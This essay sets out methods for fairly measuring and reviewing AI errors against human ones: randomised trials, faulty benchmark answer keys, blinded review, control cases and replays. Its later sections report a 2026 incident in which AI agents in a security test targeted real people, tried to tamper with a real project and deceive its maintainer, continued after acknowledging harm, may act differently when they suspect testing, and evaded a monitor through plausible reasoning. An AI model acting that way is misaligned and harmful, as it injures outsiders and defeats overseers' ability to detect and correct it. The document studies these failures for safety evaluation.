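Researchers can estimate both effects by giving people the AI's advice in a random selection of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses such a trial, which covered 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release each person without a deposit or demand cash bail. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula that uses a person's age and criminal history.

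A judge deciding on bail can make two kinds of error. The judge can release somebody who then commits a crime, which the court can observe. The judge can also demand bail from somebody who would have stayed out of trouble without it, which nobody can observe because that person was not released without bail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which outcomes become known.

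Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. The number who would stay out of trouble if released without bail should be about the same in both groups, although nobody knows that number. Some of these people are released and do stay out of trouble, and the rest get bail they didn't need. If 620 are released and stay out of trouble when the judge has no advice, and 600 when the judge has it, the advice has led to about 20 more needless bail decisions. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the number of needless decisions in either group. The comparison of interval cancers in the MASAI trial relied on similar reasoning about undiscovered cancers.

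Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. They could calculate only upper and lower limits on how the formula would have done by itself, because when the judge demanded bail from someone the formula would have released, nobody knows how that person would have behaved without it. The limits were still narrow enough to show that the formula would have demanded needless bail more often than the judge, as would Llama 3, an older language model. These results are based on interim data from one court and cover two simple or outdated systems, so the method matters more here than the findings about AI.

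### When the answer key is wrong

A fair comparison still fails if the reference standard contains errors. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, using solutions from the experts who contributed the problems. The researchers initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the AI's answer. GPT-6 Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

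The experts had therefore made more errors on these problems than the AI. They were not taking a test, so this is not a proper human baseline. But if the disputed answers had not been rechecked, the experts' mistakes would have been counted as the AI's. Rechecking disputed answers doesn't reveal mistakes that the expert and the AI share. Such mistakes should be rare, because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, but some of the experts had used AI to help with their solutions.

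In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 apparent AI errors on six physics benchmarks. Only 19 were the model's mistakes. Flawed benchmark questions or solutions caused 194, and faulty grading caused the other 95, as when a program rejected a correct formula because its terms were arranged differently.

On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so they could find undeserved failures but not undeserved passes. They removed 86 of the 202 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam as flawed, and the model's score rose from 47% to 79%. Removing 86 questions that the model always failed would have raised the score to about 82% even if no other marks changed, so the selection alone could account for the whole increase.

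The other two benchmarks provide better evidence, because the physicists reviewed questions whether or not the model had answered them correctly. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of materials, the physicists repaired 29 questions and dropped one. The model's score rose from 61% to 87%, so the original benchmark had made it look much worse at physics than it was.

Some cases have no clear right answer. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 500 chest X-rays for which the reference standard was the majority vote of five radiologists. When the five were unanimous, three other radiologists agreed with them about 95% of the time. When the five split three to two, the others agreed with the majority only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. X-rays that divide the experts are therefore of little use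 for telling a good reader from a poor one.

This can make an AI seem as good as a radiologist when it is not. One task was to spot medical devices in the images, scored by F1, which combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On the unanimous cases, the radiologists scored 0.98 and two AI models from 2025 scored more than 0.22 lower. On the cases with a three-to-two split, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how far the experts agreed. Separate reporting matters more in reviews of misses than in most comparisons, because a film that somebody has already misread is more likely than average to divide the experts.

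### Human scores without a method

Readers can check whether a comparison was equal only if the researchers describe how they tested the people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in 101 reports that introduced benchmarks on answering questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Without these details, other researchers can't repeat the tests, though the tests may still have been sound.

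Kang and colleagues measured how much such details matter by giving 960 questions from ten benchmarks to 120 people under four conditions. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they answered 66.9% correctly. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they answered 81.0% correctly. Of the 20 AI models that took the same test, 13 beat the people who saw the image briefly, but only six beat those who had unlimited time. A company could therefore truthfully report that most of these models did better or worse than people, depending on which of these two conditions it used.

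Even the scores from the better condition understate human ability. On V*, a benchmark with tiny details in large images, people scored at most 60.6%, although the published human score is 98.95%. The participants couldn't enlarge the images, and some of the details may have been too small to see on their screens. Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first, giving them as much time as they want, and using the same questions, answer options and scoring for people and models. If the details are small, people should also be able to zoom in, or the report should state that the screen limited their score.

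*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be misused, similarly asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the resources these people could use and any differences between their test and the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading models from spring 2025 with this standard. All three developers provided some of the recommended details about their evaluations, but inconsistently, and a few details were missing from every report.

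## How to review AI errors without inflating or hiding them

Warning reviewers about hindsight bias takes little effort, but it rarely works. Harley and colleagues told people about the bias and asked them to avoid it, but this did not reduce it. Chen's study of 16 radiologists appears to be an exception, though the warning may have changed their answers without reducing the bias itself.

Researchers have also tried to help reviewers think like someone who doesn't know the outcome. This has worked better than warning them about hindsight bias, but withholding the outcome is more reliable.

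### Helping reviewers to set the outcome aside

*Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, 2012) summarises earlier attempts to counter hindsight bias. A meta-analysis of 95 studies put the average bias at 0.39 standard deviations and found no significant benefit from techniques meant to reduce it. In another study, people remained biased after repeated tests with feedback on their answers.

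Another approach is to have reviewers argue for outcomes that did not happen. In a 1988 study by Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists who had to give a reason why each of three possible diagnoses might be correct were less likely to show the bias than those who gave no reasons. Results elsewhere are mixed. Of the 18 questions Wu and colleagues count across five studies, 10 showed significantly less bias and two showed significantly more. One explanation for the increases is that people who struggle to think of alternatives decide that the actual outcome must have been inevitable. Asking a reviewer for one or two reasons why a scan might have looked harmless is therefore probably safer than asking for a long list.

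Wu and colleagues tried showing people where the original viewers had looked. Students watched blurred photographs become partly clear and judged whether each one contained a person. Other students, who had already seen the clear photographs, estimated how many of the first group had said yes. Halfway through, this second group began to see moving dots that marked where the first group had looked.

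For photographs that contained a person, the bias fell from 6.7 percentage points in the first half to 3.2 in the second. But it also fell from 7.9 to 6.3 in a control group that never saw the dots, and the difference between the two improvements could be due to chance (p = 0.20). The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the evidence.

There is better evidence that the dots made the estimates more accurate, because errors shrank significantly more than in the control group (p < 0.01). The control group's bias fell slightly, but its accuracy did not improve. Wu and colleagues suspect that some students in this group noticed what the experiment was about and tried to compensate. A warning could similarly make error reviewers more lenient on average but no better at telling excusable errors from inexcusable ones.

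Few hospitals record a radiologist's eye movements, but AI agents usually leave a log of what they opened and in what order. Reviewers could go through the log one step at a time, seeing only what the agent had seen by that point. This might help as the dots did, though that is a guess, and it takes little effort to try.

### Keeping the outcome and the source hidden

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests how much to hide from reviewers. Before making their estimates, some students saw the clear photograph, some only read whether it contained a person, and some got neither. The researchers compared photographs with and without a person that had drawn the same share of yes answers from the original viewers. Students who had seen the clear versions gave estimates 35 percentage points higher for the photographs with a person. The gap was 18 points for students who had only read the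 answer and 8 points for those who got neither.

If the same holds for scans, a hospital that hides the later scan but tells reviewers that the patient had cancer would leave between a third and a half of the bias in place. Mixed and embedded reviews hide both the later scan and the diagnosis.

Reviewers also shouldn't know whether a person or an AI produced the output. This worked for measurements in the Cedars-Sinai heart trial, but it is harder for written work, because an AI's reports may have a recognisable style. Somebody outside the review can put all the reports into the same template first. At the end, the reviewers can guess the source of each report, as the cardiologists in the trial did.

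Reviewers eventually have to know the outcome to learn from the case. If they write down a verdict first, as English breast-screening reviewers do, nobody has to rely on their memory of what they thought. In a small 1987 study that Wu and colleagues cite, people who saw a written record of their earlier thoughts showed less hindsight bias when they recalled their judgments. An organisation can also use the record to count how many verdicts change once reviewers know the outcome, and so measure its reviewers' bias.

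### Looking for errors that nobody reported

Checking a random sample of tasks that drew no complaint helps reviewers estimate how many errors went unreported, which hiding the outcome can't do. Suppose an AI agent completes 10,000 tasks, users complain about 200 of them, and reviewers confirm 100 errors, for a known error rate of 1%. The reviewers then check a random 490 of the other 9,800 tasks and find five more errors. They checked one task in 20, so the tasks without complaints probably contain about 100 errors, and the true rate is about 2%. With only five errors in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.3%, but this estimate is still much more informative than the complaints alone.

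Random samples are less useful for very rare failures, because a sample of a few hundred would probably contain none. Organisations then have to search everything, and they need control cases to find out how much the search misses.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for security tests in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of tests that also had internet access and contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter picked out. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

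The four incidents served as control cases, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so the search may do worse on other kinds of incidents.

### Correcting for the reviewers' own errors

With enough control cases, reviewers can correct the error rate itself. The outputs they flag are a mixture of real errors that they detected and correct outputs that they flagged by mistake. The flagged share therefore equals the true error rate times the detection rate, plus the share of correct outputs times the false-flag rate. Rearranging this gives:

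true rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

The organisation finds the detection rate by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers flag. It finds the false-flag rate the same way, using outputs known to be correct. The table shows an invented example.

| | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that reviewers flagged | 12% | 10% |
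| Planted errors that they detected | 80% | 80% |
| Correct outputs that they wrongly flagged | 5% | 2% |
| Corrected error rate | 9.3% | 10.3% |

The AI's corrected error rate is (12 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 7/75, so about 93 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong. The reviewers detect 75 of those and also flag 45 of the 907 correct outputs, for a total of 120 flags. More than a third of the flags on the AI's work are therefore the reviewers' mistakes, compared with 18 of the 100 flags on the people's work. After the correction, the AI appears more accurate than the people instead of less.

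The correction is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. This is difficult to arrange because people tend to plant errors that they themselves can see. If the reviewers detect 80% of the planted errors but only 60% of the AI's real ones, the AI's true error rate is 12.7%, and it does worse than the people after all. The correction will also be wrong if the reference standard misidentifies which control outputs are correct.

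Reviewers must judge the control cases under the same conditions as the real ones, without being able to tell which are which. In an informed review, each control case therefore needs an outcome too, even an invented one like the later tumours that Littlefair and colleagues described for normal X-rays. Otherwise the control cases would not show how many false flags come from hindsight.

A small number of control cases also leaves a wide margin of error. Suppose the reviewers in the example judged 1,000 ordinary outputs, 200 planted errors and 200 correct control outputs for the AI, and the same numbers for the people. The margin of error on the difference between 9.3% and 10.3% would be nearly six percentage points either way, so the reviewers could not tell whether the AI or the people were more accurate, though they would still have shown that the original ranking was unreliable.

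When errors are rare, false flags can outnumber correct ones. If reviewers flag 4% of outputs but wrongly flag 5% of the correct control cases, the formula gives a negative error rate. A negative rate means only that the review cannot distinguish the true rate from zero.

### Running the system again

Unlike a radiologist who has learned the outcome, an AI system can give a fresh first reading, because in a replay it has no memory of the first attempt or of what followed. Reviewers can replay a failure hundreds of times to find out whether it was a fluke, and change one input at a time to see what would have prevented it.

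This works only with the same version of the system, because a newer one may have learned the outcome in training. *HindsightBench* (2026) tests 15 language models for this problem. A model asked to reason as if it were September 2008 can use what it learned about later events without mentioning it. Earlier research cited in the paper found that this advantage can remain even when the names in the data are hidden.

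### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The most detailed public example of a replay followed an incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI had set AI agents a security challenge on a simulated network and deliberately given them internet access. Some of the agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to tamper with a real software project and deceive its maintainer, who refused the change. AISI's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm, according to its *Incident Report*.

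The programmer Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's technical paper as reporting "19 instances" of unsanctioned action across "122 evaluation attempts". The 19 instances are individual actions from 10 runs, so the figures don't mean that 19 of the 122 runs, or 16%, went wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions in one run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

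| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The mistaken 16% would be too high for the exercise as a whole and too low for Mythos 5. Even the 21% is uncertain, because if the 43 runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.

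AISI also describes what it believed beforehand. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It did not expect agents to use the access against real people, and it had not told them not to because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction.

AISI wrote this account after the incident, when its staff could have misremembered events and had a reason to present their earlier judgment as sensible. Outsiders risked the opposite error, overstating how predictable the behaviour was. On 5 August, Willison called it "entirely unsurprising", given the agents' internet access and the disabled safety filters. That may be a sound judgment, but hindsight bias could also have led to it.

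Evidence from before the incident is a better guide to what AISI could have foreseen. On 21 July, four days before the agents' actions began on 25 July, OpenAI disclosed an incident that AISI later compared with its own, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The same day, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities. Cheating on a test is much less serious than targeting strangers, so neither publication made the incident predictable, but they gave AISI some reason to reconsider the internet access. If AISI had recorded before the tests how likely it thought such behaviour was, reviewers would not now have to reconstruct that estimate.

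### What the replays found

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run for AISI. An agent on a long task regularly condenses its history into a summary, so they could restart Mythos 5 from a summary made just before it tried to tamper with the software project. A simulator with no internet connection then responded to the model's actions.

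The original summary described real people as if they were simulated, so the researchers first made its wording neutral. They then added clarifications that suggested or stated outright that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

Mythos 5 continued in every run, even with all 16 clarifications about the maintainer. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. A reviewer of a human error has to guess whether another warning would have made a difference, but here the researchers could measure it. They only tested the instruction together with the 16 clarifications, however, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have worked by itself in July.

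The researchers also questioned the model directly. With about four clarifications, it answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still continued the attack when it resumed the task. Five of the six other models also often continued when they said a real person would be harmed. The result depends partly on the wording, because only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when asked whether the maintainer was real. Even so, asking an AI whether it would make an error is a poor substitute for running it on the task, just as a radiologist saying "I wouldn't have missed that" is poor evidence.

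Hindsight can still influence how people design a replay. The designers here chose to restart Mythos 5 just before its most serious action because they knew what came next. The replays therefore measure how often the model continues from that point, but give little information about how often it gets there. Reviewers would also have to replay the task from the beginning to find that out.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid reasons models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. They found no clearly invalid reasons for believing the maintainer was real, and took this as a sign of motivated reasoning. But they knew the maintainer was real, and people notice bad arguments less readily when they agree with the conclusion. Several of the reasons are circular whether or not the maintainer was real, such as the argument that the exercise must be solvable and so the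 target must belong to it. It would be worth asking people who don't know the truth to judge the others.

### What a replay cannot settle

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 attempted the most serious step, delivering harmful code to an outsider, in 60% of runs. In the real exercise, only 21% of its runs involved any unsanctioned action. The two figures are compatible because every invented scenario began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge, which may have pushed the model towards other methods. Neither figure measures how often the model would act this way in ordinary use, where it would have different tasks and more safeguards.

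Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, correctly concluded in 89% of these runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated. A model may attack more freely if it believes its targets are imaginary, but hold back if it believes somebody is testing its behaviour. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of such a behavioural test in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models considered it much more often and also attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models behave better or are just better at recognising a test.

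Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never attempted the most serious step, but they might in other runs. If a system fails with probability p on each run, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 5% when p is 3/n, so after n runs without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. That is about 1% for Opus 5.5, which had 300 runs, and about 0.6% for GPT-5.5, which had 500. A system with a 1% failure rate would fail about 100 times in 10,000 such tasks.

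The rule applies only if the runs are independent. The 300 runs of Opus 5.5 were three attempts at each of the 100 scenarios. If attempts at the same scenario tend to end the same way, the test is equivalent to closer to 100 independent runs, and the upper limit is closer to 3%. The rule also covers only the conditions in the test, so the limit may not hold elsewhere if the model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested.

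### Language models as reviewers

Järviniemi and colleagues had a language model, Opus 5, classify the results of all these runs, although Opus 5 was also one of the models under test. People could not have read so many transcripts closely. An AI reviewer also has an advantage over a human one, because an organisation can give it a private case without the outcome and know that no colleague has told it what happened.

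If the AI reviewer does know the outcome, there is little reason to think it is immune to hindsight bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some of the models. Those models are now old, but *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which knowing the outcome shifted models' judgments of clinical histories in a way consistent with hindsight bias.

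Jhang's experiments, on models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, include a test that an organisation could adapt to its own cases. The model first estimates how likely an outcome is from a description of the situation. In separate runs, the tester tells the model that the outcome happened and asks what it would have predicted, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside. The difference between the first estimate and the later ones measures the bias. Fischhoff had to compare different groups of students, but a single language model can give all the answers because it keeps no memory between runs. If the model learned about the case in training, though, even its first estimate is not true foresight.

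Jhang also tested whether models become less biased when they give five weighted estimates instead of one. Of 45 preregistered tests on several kinds of judgment, 11 confirmed the predicted direction. Only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had decided in advance would matter, and it was an increase in error.

AI reviewers also shouldn't be told who produced the work. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), language models compared pairs of answers labelled by source. They most favoured answers labelled as an expert's, then a person's, then a language model's, then an unknown author's. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the labels, so anyone checking only the explanations would have missed most of the bias. The experiments used older models such as GPT-4o, but hiding the source is easy enough to do without waiting for newer results.

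An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, one of Anthropic's automated monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Reviewers, whether human or AI, should therefore judge what the agent did before reading its reasoning. AI reviewers need control cases as much as human reviewers do, especially when they come from the same model family as the system under review and may miss the same errors.

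### A procedure for reviewing AI errors

Reviewers should not know the outcome when they count errors, but they need to know it to learn from those errors. A review can do both by counting the errors before revealing the outcome. Urgent repairs should not wait for either step.

To count the errors:

1. Before anyone looks at a case, write down what counts as an error, how many reviewers must agree, and what the number of errors will be divided by. Before an AI system goes into use, its operators should also write down which failures they expect and how likely they think each one is.
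2. Draw random samples of the AI's outputs and of people's outputs on the same kind of task. Count the failures that came to light through complaints or accidents separately.
3. Put all the outputs into the same format and remove the source and the outcome. Add planted errors and outputs known to be correct, but keep errors as uncommon as the budget allows, because reviewers flag more when errors are common.
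4. Have at least two reviewers judge each case alone, using only the information that was available at the time. They should record what the error is, where it is and how sure they are, and nobody should change these verdicts later.
5. Correct the error rates for the AI and for people with the formula, and report them with their margins of error. Publish the uncorrected rates and the results on the control cases too.
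6. Replay serious AI failures on the same version of the system, both from the beginning and from just before the failure. Report how many runs there were, how many failed and how often the system seemed to suspect a test.

To learn from them:

7. Tell the reviewers the outcome and the source, and have them record a second verdict beside the first. Count how many verdicts changed.
8. Discuss the cases that looked like errors only after the outcome was known. Ask somebody to give one or two reasons why each output seemed reasonable at the time. Some of these cases will be products of hindsight, but others may reveal a warning sign that every blinded reviewer has a habit of overlooking.
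9. Use everything that came out of the discussion to improve training, instructions and safeguards, but leave the error rates from step 5 unchanged.
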